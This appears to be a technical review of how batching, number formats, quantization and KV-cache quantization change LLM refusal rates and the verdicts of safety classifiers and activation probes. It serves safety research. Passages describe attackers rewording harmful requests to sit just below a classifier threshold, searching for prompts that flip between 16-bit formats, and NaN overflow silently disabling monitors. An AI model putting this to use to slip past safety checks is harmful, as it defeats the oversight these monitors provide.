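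User complaints alone can't identify the cause of a problem. In April 2026, after users again reported worse answers, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced those reports to three changes in the company's coding product and related tools. The systems that run the model were unaffected.

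## Refusal when the weights stay the same and the arithmetic changes

In direct tests on small open models, changing the batch size or 16-bit format did change what a model refused, but rarely. Most estimates range from 1 changed label in 600 to 1 in 25, and much of that range comes from differences in prompts and scoring. All the tests ran on GPUs, so they don't show how often a TPU's arithmetic would change a refusal.

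### A safety signal that shrank under review

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, combined four experiments on batching. In the first, Kadadekar ran the same prompts through three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and batch sizes from 1 to 32, and checked whether the label on each reply changed. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions designed to expose social bias. Capability prompts, which tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, served as a control to show whether batching disturbed safety behaviour more than capability.

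Safety labels at first seemed to change more often than capability labels, in 0.51 percent of comparisons versus 0.14 percent. A smaller repeat, on a subset of prompts that apparently had a higher share of borderline cases, gave 1.68 and 0.42 percent.

Most of this signal came from the automatic scoring, which looks for typical refusal phrases. If a rounding difference turns "I can't help with that" into "That isn't something I'll assist with", the model still refuses, but the scorer may record compliance. A curly apostrophe in place of a straight one can also prevent a match. Much of the capability test is multiple-choice, which leaves less wording to misread. Harmless rewording therefore produces false flips more often on the safety test, and this alone could make safety answers appear to flip more often than capability answers.

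A single reviewer read 63 candidate flips and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were artefacts such as reworded refusals. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16 percent but doesn't give the number of comparisons. Seventeen flips at that rate would mean about 10,600 comparisons, or about a third of the experiment's 31,410 scored replies. If the corrected rate refers to safety prompts, it is nearly the same as the 0.14 percent rate for capability.

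The reviewer read only the replies that the scorer had flagged, so the review could lower the estimate but not raise it. It would not have found a flip that the scorer missed, such as a reply that opens with an apology and then complies.

### Fifteen models

Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and found no general excess of safety label changes, which occurred 0.94 times as often as capability label changes. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across the models. Kadadekar also grouped the models by four types of alignment training. The groups' average rates were within 0.28 percentage points of each other, but 15 models are too few to rule out a real difference between types.

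The best predictor of a model's safety flips was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is inevitable, since a label can't change unless the text does, and every rewording gives the scorer a chance to make a mistake. The measure is still a useful first check because a developer can compare two sets of replies without judging whether any of them is safe.

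Of the flips with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. On balance, batching made these models slightly more likely to refuse. The two-to-one split is too uneven to be chance if the flips are independent, but they may not be, because one prompt can flip at several batch sizes. Kadadekar also used automatic scoring here, so many of the 240 flips may be false.

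Comparisons between inference engines also give no sign that safety behaviour is especially fragile. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, ran three small models under five serving frameworks and found larger differences on factual tests than on tests of social bias. This is only modest support, because a bias test doesn't measure refusal and the frameworks differed in more than arithmetic. LangChain, for example, used the same engine and weights as the baseline but handled the prompts differently, and its results differed significantly in 16 of 33 comparisons.

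### Other requests in the same batch

One customer's requests could in principle affect whether a model refuses another's. To test this, Kadadekar kept the batch size at 8 and varied the other prompts in the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect on the refusal rate, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points. That threshold is nine times the uncorrected flip rate in the first experiment, so the result rules out only a large effect.

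The test was also weaker than it looks, because Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases. A request that ran alone could not be affected by others, so including it would make any real effect look smaller. Cankaya's experiments are better evidence against a large effect, because the contents of other requests never changed a result.

Only 31 flips occurred, and 28 of them went in the unsafe direction, the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models. The flips come from three conditions and may include the same prompts more than once, so they are weak evidence that sharing a batch makes models less safe. Together, the two experiments don't establish that batching pushes refusals in either direction.

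### Rerunning the flips with batch-invariant kernels

In the fourth experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first. The prompts ran on an NVIDIA H100, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with kernels that keep the order of additions fixed for every batch size.

| Kernels | Prompts | Changed text | Changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
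| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is convincing because the text itself stayed the same, so a scoring error can't explain it. On this server, the order of additions caused the flips. The result also gives operators a way to prevent the flips, with some loss of speed.

The 22 flips in the row above are harder to interpret. All were on safety prompts, but only 15 went in the same direction as before, and some may again be scoring artefacts. The rate of 22 out of 55 prompts is also not an estimate of how often refusals flip in general, because Kadadekar chose prompts that had already flipped once. The other 33 prompts kept their labels this time, so a prompt that flips on one system may be stable on another.

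### float16 and bfloat16

Kadadekar (2026) tested the change of format in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, a study of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once to save time. Under greedy decoding, the main model's choices should determine the replies, so they should be the same with or without the draft model.

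In float16, the replies were the same in 91 percent of 2,859 comparisons. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding, because checking several tokens at once changes the order of additions. Ten of the 267 changed replies, or 0.35 percent of all comparisons, also got a different safety label. This rate is close to the batch-size figures and, like them, comes from an automatic scorer.

Kadadekar then repeated the runs in bfloat16. The table compares the two formats for the three main models on harmful requests from AdvBench and a separate set of jailbreak prompts.

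| Main model | Replies identical in both formats | Refusal of harmful requests, float16 / bfloat16 | Safe replies to jailbreaks, float16 / bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.9% | 79.0% / 78.0% | 58.3% / 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.2% | 97.0% / 97.0% | 40.8% / 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.7% | 98.0% / 98.0% | 57.5% / 59.3% |

About half to two-thirds of the replies changed, yet the refusal rate for harmful requests moved by at most one percentage point. Kadadekar also inspected 600 of the changed replies by hand. Most had synonyms or slightly different phrasing, and none had switched between refusal and compliance. If the 600 were independent, the true share of changed replies that switched would probably be below 0.5 percent. But the runs repeated the same prompts under several settings, so the upper limit is higher than that.

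These results make a large effect on refusals unlikely for these models, but they can't exclude a small one. The smallest difference that Kadadekar's comparisons could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points. The rates also show only the net change, so the Qwen models' rates could be equal even if some refusals were lost and as many others gained.

Pape and colleagues found that jailbreak vulnerability differed by up to 8.9 points across inference engines. Batching and changes in number format probably don't explain the difference, since their standard setup processed one request at a time and used float16 throughout.

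### Random seeds and temperature

Refusals also vary when nobody changes the configuration. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 12 to 58 percent of the replies were identical between runs. The researchers attribute this to changes in how the server batched the requests. Between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts flipped, about equally in both directions. The requests were probably written in altered characters, the paper's main subject, so verdicts on plain requests may be more stable.

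Answers to math problems flip at a similar rate. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that 1.2 to 2.3 percent of outcomes on GSM8K changed between two greedy runs with identical settings, again about evenly in both directions.

Deliberate randomness in sampling has a larger effect. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts had replies with different labels.

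That figure isn't directly comparable with Kadadekar's, because each prompt had 20 chances to produce a different label. It also counts changes between refusal and partial compliance. With only two labels, the average falls from 24.9 percent to 17.8 percent if partial answers count as compliance, or to 11.4 percent if they count as refusals.

The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so Larsen's five greedy runs were repeats of the same run. Even so, 4.9 to 12.0 percent of prompts changed label at least once. Some of these changes came from the judge, which ran with random sampling. Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them.

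A rough conversion makes the results comparable. Two randomly chosen runs disagree 40 percent of the time if an unstable prompt's five labels split four to one, and 60 percent of the time if they split three to two. Applying this conversion to Larsen's flip rates and average agreement scores gives the last two rows of the table below. The batch-size rows come from Kadadekar and the fourth row from Zhang and colleagues.

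| Difference between the two runs | Scoring | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, three models | Automatic | 0.51% |
| Batch size, three models | Automatic, then human review | about 0.16% |
| Batch size, 15 models | Automatic | 0 to 2.39%, by model |
| None intended, greedy decoding | Judge model | 1.0 to 4.3% |
| None intended, greedy decoding | Judge model | about 2 to 6% |
| Random seed, temperature 1 | Judge model | about 6 to 12% |

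In Larsen's study, sampling at temperature 1 changed labels roughly two to five times as often as repeating a greedy run. The gap between Larsen's figures and Kadadekar's reviewed rate is much wider, but the two studies used different models, prompts and scoring. For a service that samples its replies, random draws probably change far more individual refusals than rounding does. A user can sometimes get an answer to a refused request by asking again. About 13 percent of Larsen's prompt-model pairs produced at least one compliant reply, and Larsen estimates that the median pair among these would take two tries to produce one.

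Random variation between samples averages out over many samples, but a format that consistently made refusals slightly less likely would lower the average refusal rate. Detecting such a shift would take many samples per prompt in each format, but Kadadekar's comparison of formats used only greedy decoding.

How often refusals flip also depends on the prompts. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, a request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that measure, 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Rounding can change a refusal only where refusing and complying are nearly tied, so a test of clearly dangerous requests should show fewer flips than a test of borderline ones.

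People can also search for such near-ties on purpose. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches for prompts that a model refuses in one 16-bit format and answers in the other. On average, 84 percent of the searches succeeded, and a search needed to find only one such prompt to succeed. If 1 candidate in 1,000 made the formats disagree, even a random search through 10,000 candidates would almost always find one, although an ordinary user would rarely come across it. The 84 percent therefore matters for defending against a deliberate attacker, but it doesn't estimate how many refusals would change if a developer moved a model from one format to the other.

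## Refusal after quantization to 8 and 4 bits

Quantization changes the weights themselves, so it can alter refusals more than a new batch size or 16-bit format does. In most tests of open models, 8-bit versions refused about as often as the originals. The 4-bit results conflict, with some versions losing most of their refusals, others changing little, and a few refusing more than before. The best evidence so far suggests that the outcome depends on the rounding errors in each version, which cannot be identified from the bit count or a quality test.

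### How software chooses the rounded weights

In most of these tests, "8-bit" and "4-bit" refer only to the stored weights. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, and the activations stay at 16 bits.

A 4-bit number can take sixteen values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits each weight matrix into groups of, for example, 64 weights and spaces the sixteen values evenly across each group's range. If a group runs from −0.08 to 0.07, the values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.03. The file also stores a scale and an offset for every group. At 16 bits each, they add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model takes 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya (2026) rounded small models this way in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, and the errors in a typical matrix came to 9 percent of its overall size. With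 8 bits there are 256 values, so the steps are 17 times smaller.

Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, are designed to preserve each layer's output rather than the weights alone. Both first run sample text, called calibration data, through the original model. GPTQ rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. Suppose two weights, 0.033 and 0.044, always receive equal inputs. Round-to-nearest makes them 0.03 and 0.04, which add up to 0.07 instead of 0.077. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.03, adds the missing 0.003 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.047 to 0.05. The total is then 0.08, which is closer to 0.077, although the second weight is further from its original value. AWQ uses the calibration data to find the weights that multiply large activations. It scales those weights up before rounding, which reduces their relative rounding error, and compensates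 for the scaling elsewhere in the model.

Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. A GGUF file can use any of several rounding recipes, identified by labels such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. The number after the Q gives the approximate number of bits per weight. Kaya's Q4_K_M files used 5 bits per weight.

Calibration data can matter because the usual choice, text such as encyclopedia articles, contains no requests to refuse, so nothing in it steers the method towards preserving refusals. None of these audits measured how much this affects refusals, but the effect on other abilities can be large. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) made two 4-bit GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B from different calibration data. On MedQA, a medical exam with four options per question, the version calibrated on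 Wikipedia text answered 53.1 percent of questions correctly, while the version calibrated on MedQA's own training questions got 26.9 percent, which is close to guessing.

### Conflicting audits

Audits have produced conflicting results on whether 4-bit quantization generally makes models less safe. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied four quantization methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Every method raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared about 322,000 replies from float16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of nine models. For seven of the nine, the 4-bit version was no easier to attack than the float16 version. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose attack success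 rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

Fine-tuning explains part of the disagreement. Three of Chen and colleagues' four methods train the model further as part of quantization, and even light fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The attack success rate for 4-bit Llama-2 was 17 to 42 percent when these methods used ten harmless conversations, and 71 to 85 percent when they used ten harmful examples. These figures are better evidence of the danger of bad training data than of the effect of rounding.

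AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it is a better test of how quantization itself affects refusal. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.3 percent for the original Llama-2 and 42.4 percent for the 4-bit AWQ version, but the AWQ figure comes from different sampling settings, which were known to weaken refusals. With matching settings, the rate still rose substantially, from 25.1 to 42.4 percent in the worst case and by 4.5 to 16.8 percentage points in the other five.

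Prasad and Pal made the 8-bit versions with GPTQ and the 4-bit versions with AWQ, so a difference between the two could come from the method or the bit count. They also varied the sampling temperature and found that it mattered more than quantization. Their measure of unstable decisions reached 53 percent at temperature 1. Quantization and higher temperature did not systematically amplify each other's effects.

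The same quantization method can also affect two models differently. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,067 questions that a cautious model would often decline. A judge model, which agreed with human raters 92 percent of the time, labelled the replies. QuIP# and AQLM, which appear in the table, round several weights together.

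| Version | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit, QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| 2-bit, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Kharinaev and colleagues later extended the audit to 66 quantized versions and still found no method that was consistently best.

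In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar found no consistent link between quality and safety scores. Kadadekar also looked for versions whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 percentage points while their quality score had dropped by no more than 2. Nine of the 45 quantized versions met both conditions, including seven of the eleven that used AWQ or GPTQ. One GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.5 points on a quality score that compares replies with reference answers, but its refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points. A developer who tested safety only after a drop in quality would have approved this version without a safety test.

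The 68-point figure is probably too high. It apparently comes from keyword matching, which can miss refusals with unusual openings, and the damaged versions tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. When a judge model labelled the replies, the largest change was 51 points among GPTQ versions and 57 among AWQ versions. One of the nine, a 3-bit GGUF version, would no longer meet the 10-point condition, because no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points on the judge's labels. The main finding still holds, since several AWQ and GPTQ versions dropped by far more than 10 points.

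Twagirayezu and Mitra found a similar mismatch when they gave 450 harmful medical requests to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all of its exam accuracy at 4 bits, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent, so it must have answered at least 30 requests that the original refused. The fall is about twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence of a real decline in one model out of five. Meditron-7B had the largest relative drop, 28.3 percent, but the original refused only 10.2 percent of requests, so the drop amounts to 13 requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more at 4 bits, although this may be an artifact of the keyword scoring.

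Testing only in English can miss much of the damage that quantization does to safety. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, gave three models the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of safe replies after 4-bit quantization.

| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic |
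|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |

Korean and Arabic did worse than English in every row. Some of the missing safe replies may be garbled text rather than harmful answers, because Al Hakim and colleagues put nonsensical replies in a separate category. Accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test also fell from 76.5 to 34.7 percent for the GPTQ version of Llama.

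### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to explain why audits disagree. For each comparison, Kaya gave the same prompts to the original bfloat16 model and a quantized version, using greedy decoding. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data.

In one condition, Kaya began a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and recorded whether the model continued it or refused. Refusals are known to be weakest in this situation, so any damage from quantization should be easiest to see there. Kaya also tested an 8-bit version of each model to find out how many labels change when quantization barely affects how well the model predicts text.

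| Compared with the original | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical replies, 8-bit | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Changed labels, 8-bit | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Net shift in harmful replies, 8-bit (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Changed labels, 4-bit | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Net shift in harmful replies, 4-bit (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

At 8 bits, up to a tenth of the labels changed, but none of the net shifts was distinguishable from zero. Random variation between runs can't explain the changed labels, because the original models gave identical text when Kaya repeated 100 of the prompts. Labels probably changed more often than they would in ordinary use, because the supplied opening leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

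Only Qwen2.5-3B had a significant shift at 4 bits. Its share of harmful replies rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent according to the judge model. In a sample that Kaya labelled by hand, without knowing which version had written each reply, the rise was 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 33. The two estimates differ mostly because of replies that the 128-token limit cut off. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to count it only if the harmful content itself appeared. The share of harmful replies rose by both measures, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

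In the other condition, Kaya gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts and let them choose how to begin their responses. Here the model that changed was Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 45.0 percent of the prompts in bfloat16 and 34.8 percent at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points. On 54 prompts only the bfloat16 version complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit version did. The 8-bit version's compliance rate was within 1.3 points of the bfloat16 version's.

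The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plain safe requests hardly changed. The 4-bit version may be less helpful to a user with an unusual but legitimate request.

The Qwen3-4B results show how a small audit can mislead. On an initial set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit version complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 percentage points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

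### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

One possible explanation for these shifts is that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would push a given model in the same direction. Alternatively, the direction could depend on which weights the rounding moves up and which it moves down. To find out, Kaya calculated the rounding error

E = Ŵ − W

where W is the original weights and Ŵ is the 4-bit weights after conversion back to real values. Kaya then added altered versions of E to the original weights and tested the resulting models, all of which ran in bfloat16.

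When a weight of 0.033 rounds to 0.03, the error is −0.003. The mirrored version reverses the error's sign, which moves the weight to 0.036. The shuffled versions keep the same errors but assign them to different weights in the same group. The Gaussian versions replace the errors with bell-curve noise of the same overall size, and the scaled versions halve or double the original errors. The table gives each version's change in compliance with harmful requests relative to the original model, in percentage points.

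| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The top row, a check on the method, closely matches the shifts of +6.2 and −10.3 in the actual 4-bit models, even though the software was now doing ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic. The rounded weights therefore caused the shifts, not the code that handles 4-bit numbers. Kaya ran everything on an Apple computer, but a TPU serving the same rounded weights in bfloat16 would probably show similar shifts.

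If only the size of the error mattered, the mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions should have shifted each model in the same direction as the real error. They did not. The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and mirroring the error reversed the sign of both estimates. The shift also grew roughly in proportion to the error. A simple approximation for small changes fits this pattern:

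shift ≈ a × Σ gᵢEᵢ

Here a is the scaling factor (−1 for the mirrored version), Eᵢ is the error in weight i, and gᵢ is that weight's influence on how often the model complies. Reversing every error flips the sign of the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. With random errors, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Llama shifted by −10.3 points in the actual 4-bit model and by +3.7 points in the mirrored version. Half the difference between these results, −7.0 points, is the part of the shift that reverses with the error. Half their sum, −3.3 points, is the part that stays. Up to a third of the shift may therefore be a general reaction to errors of this size. The average shift of −4.8 points in the shuffled versions is consistent with this.

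The random versions had an average effect near zero, but individual ones shifted Llama's result by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rounding itself tends to weaken or strengthen refusals. A 4-bit version may be more like one draw from a wide range of possible disturbances, and Llama's happened to be a large one. Either way, two versions with equally large errors can behave differently, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

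Kaya's results with other methods support this. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points, much like round-to-nearest, but shifted Llama-3.2-3B by only +1.0. GPTQ shifted Llama by −5.2. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, shifted Llama by −16.0 and Qwen by only −0.7. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ versions of the same Llama model lost 23 and 21 points of refusal, whereas in Kaya's study the AWQ version was about as safe as the original and the GPTQ version was safer. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different prompts, different scoring and separately quantized versions of the model. Verma's warning about the label "INT4" therefore applies even to a label that names both the model and the method.

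Kaya also found that measures of general ability would not have predicted the shifts. Of the three models, Llama lost the least accuracy in predicting text at 4 bits but had the largest shift on the jailbreak prompts. With half the real quantization error, the loss was only 0.005 units per token, probably too small for a routine quality check to detect, but compliance had already dropped by 5.8 points.

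Measurements of a model's activations have not reliably shown whether quantization weakens refusal either. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. The real rounding error moved both models' activations along that direction, as Kaya predicted, but so did errors that left refusals unchanged. In Kadadekar's audit, the direction stayed almost the same in every quantized version checked, including those that lost many refusals.

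### Results at 8 bits, 4 bits and below

The evidence for 8-bit weights is mostly reassuring. Twagirayezu and Mitra found no meaningful loss of refusals in any of five models. The largest change in Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF versions was 2.6 points. These studies could easily miss a shift of 2 or 3 points. Kaya found one possible example in an 8-bit GGUF version of Llama, where compliance fell by 2.8 points, but the drop was not significant after correction.

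Chen and colleagues report the main exception. The attack success rate was 3.4 to 15.9 points higher for their 8-bit AWQ version of Llama-2 than for the original, nearly as large an increase as for the 4-bit version. Since 8-bit rounding steps are 17 times smaller than 4-bit steps, rounding is unlikely to be the whole cause. Some other difference between the original and quantized set-ups may have contributed.

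Most of these results also don't cover full int8 arithmetic, which TPUs can do, because it requires 8-bit activations as well as 8-bit weights. Al Hakim and colleagues tested three methods that round both. FP8 and LLM.int8(), which used dynamic scales, stayed within 1.1 points of the original model in English, 2.4 in Korean and 3.6 in Arabic. SmoothQuant, a static method, worked about as well in English on Llama and Qwen but made Gemma-7B produce only invalid text. An automatic classifier labelled all of Gemma's replies on one test as harmful, so it is worth reading some of the output before trusting an extreme safety score.

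At 4 bits, the Q4_K_M recipe has the best record in these audits. It changed judged refusal by at most 2.7 points across Kadadekar's six models and produced no significant shift in either model Kaya tried it on. But it changed 11.5 to 15.8 percent of Kaya's labels, and Kadadekar rejected one of the six quantized models after the full set of safety checks. Q4_K_M is a sensible recipe to try first, but it needs the same refusal test as any other.

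Below 4 bits, the losses are larger and more consistent. Chen and colleagues found that the attack success rate for Llama-2 with AWQ rose from 17.4 percent at 4 bits to 29.5 percent at 3 bits and 38.6 percent at 2 bits. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, human raters judged 7.4 percent of the original Llama-3.1-8B's replies unsafe, compared with 13.5 percent for a 2-bit QuIP# version. The share of gibberish or repetitive replies rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent. The quantization method still matters, since Llama was safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4 bits.

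Quantizing the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens, can also weaken refusals, even when the model's weights are unchanged. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 percent. The bit count at which refusals began to collapse differed by as much as four bits between model families, so a refusal test has to use the same cache format as the live service.

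## Safety classifiers and activation monitors

Rounding differences between two serving configurations rarely change whether a safety classifier or activation probe flags identical text. The result changes far more often when a numerical difference has led the model to generate different text. Quantizing the monitored model or the classifier can also change the result.

### How often a score crosses its threshold

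Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 2 scores the same input under two serving configurations, and the second score is 0.03 higher. The verdict changes only if the first score was between 1.97 and 2. If the second score is 0.03 lower, the first must have been between 2 and 2.03. Either way, the input has to fall in a band as wide as the difference between the two scores. Averaged over all inputs, the flip rate is therefore

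P(flip) ≈ f(t) × E|D|

where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold t, D is the difference between an input's two scores, and E|D| is the average size of that difference. The approximation works if the density is nearly constant across the band and the differences near the threshold are about as large as elsewhere.

A density of 0.02 per unit means that a band one unit wide around the threshold would hold about 2 percent of inputs. If the two scores differ by 0.03 on average, the flip rate is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or 600 flips per million inputs. Felicio's formula for changed tokens has an extra factor of one half because a logit margin can't be negative, so only a change that shrinks it can cause a flip. The classifier formula doesn't have this factor because a score can cross its threshold from either side.

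The harm from the 600 flips depends on which inputs score near the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the million inputs are harmful, and their scores have a density of 0.2 per unit at the threshold. Six of them will flip (0.2 × 0.03 × 1,000). If flips are equally likely in either direction, the second configuration misses about three harmful requests that the first caught and catches about three that the first missed. The other 594 flips affect harmless requests, and about half of those are new false alarms. If no harmful request scored near the threshold, the same flip rate would cause no new missed detections.

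An attacker can make flips more likely by rewording a harmful request until it gets through, because the final version tends to score just below the threshold, where flips are most common. The same request may then pass on one server and be blocked on another. A low flip rate in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that flips are rare for such requests.

### The same probe in different configurations

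Khatri measured such flips for activation probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model ran in float32, bfloat16 and float16, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. Khatri recorded activations at four depths, for the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri trained each probe, either linear or a small neural network, on activations from a single format at batch size 4, then applied it unchanged to activations from the other configurations.

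Gemma-3-4B overflowed in float16, so Khatri discarded those runs, leaving 768 of the original 864 probes. An overflow can silently disable a monitor. If it turns the monitor's score into NaN, a program that flags scores above a threshold would flag nothing, because in standard floating-point arithmetic NaN is never greater than any number. An operator would soon notice a complete failure like Gemma's, but an overflow on a few unusual prompts would be easier to miss. Khatri recommends detecting such failures and rejecting the result.

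At the last prompt token, where both runs had read identical text, about one verdict in 1,300 changed (0.076 percent). No probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. In float32, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons across the four positions.

| Difference between the two runs | Changed verdicts at the prompt | At the 20th token, matching replies | At the 20th token, diverged replies |
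|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, float32 | 0 | 0 | no replies diverged |
| Batch size, float16 | 0.018% | 0.040% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, bfloat16 | 0.143% | 0.283% | 13.2% |
| float32 and float16 | 0.012% | 0.028% | 13.3% |
| float32 and bfloat16 | 0.117% | 0.235% | 12.9% |
| bfloat16 and float16 | 0.102% | 0.255% | 12.5% |

The results at the prompt fit the threshold formula well. Changing the batch size moved the activations about eight times as far in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected from float16's three extra fraction bits. The flip rate was also eight times as high in bfloat16. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement, because only the bfloat16 figure includes Gemma.

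Khatri found no sign that the noise pushes activations in a consistent direction. Going from a batch size of 4 to 16 moved them about as far as going from 4 to 8, as if the noise at each batch size were random and independent. The verdict flips were also roughly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other at the 20th token.

The probes' verdicts were much more stable than the models' choice of token. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered 0.143 percent of probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1 percent of first tokens. Near-ties between tokens are common, whereas these probes separated two fairly distinct classes.

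The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not spam; none was for detecting harm. The sentiment task was harder, and its probes were less stable. Their accuracy on generated text changed by an average of 0.36 percentage points between configurations, compared with 0.20 for the spam probes. A misuse probe often has to distinguish a harmful request from a very similar harmless one, so more of its scores may fall near the threshold. If the density of scores near the threshold were five times as high, the flip rate at the prompt would rise from 0.076 to about 0.4 percent, according to the formula.

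The rates for individual verdicts also come only from last-layer probes trained on float32 activations. Khatri's largest batch held 16 requests, which is small for a busy server. All the runs used NVIDIA GPUs, and for the two larger models, the comparisons with float32 changed the GPU as well as the number format.

### Noise in the monitor and changes in the text

By the 20th generated token, 2.76 percent of verdicts differed between runs. To find out why, Khatri separated the replies whose tokens matched at all four recorded positions from those that had diverged. Verdicts changed on 12.9 percent of the diverged replies. On matching replies, the rate was between 0.12 and 0.15 percent at every generated position. About a fifth of the replies had diverged, and they accounted for roughly 96 percent of the changed verdicts.

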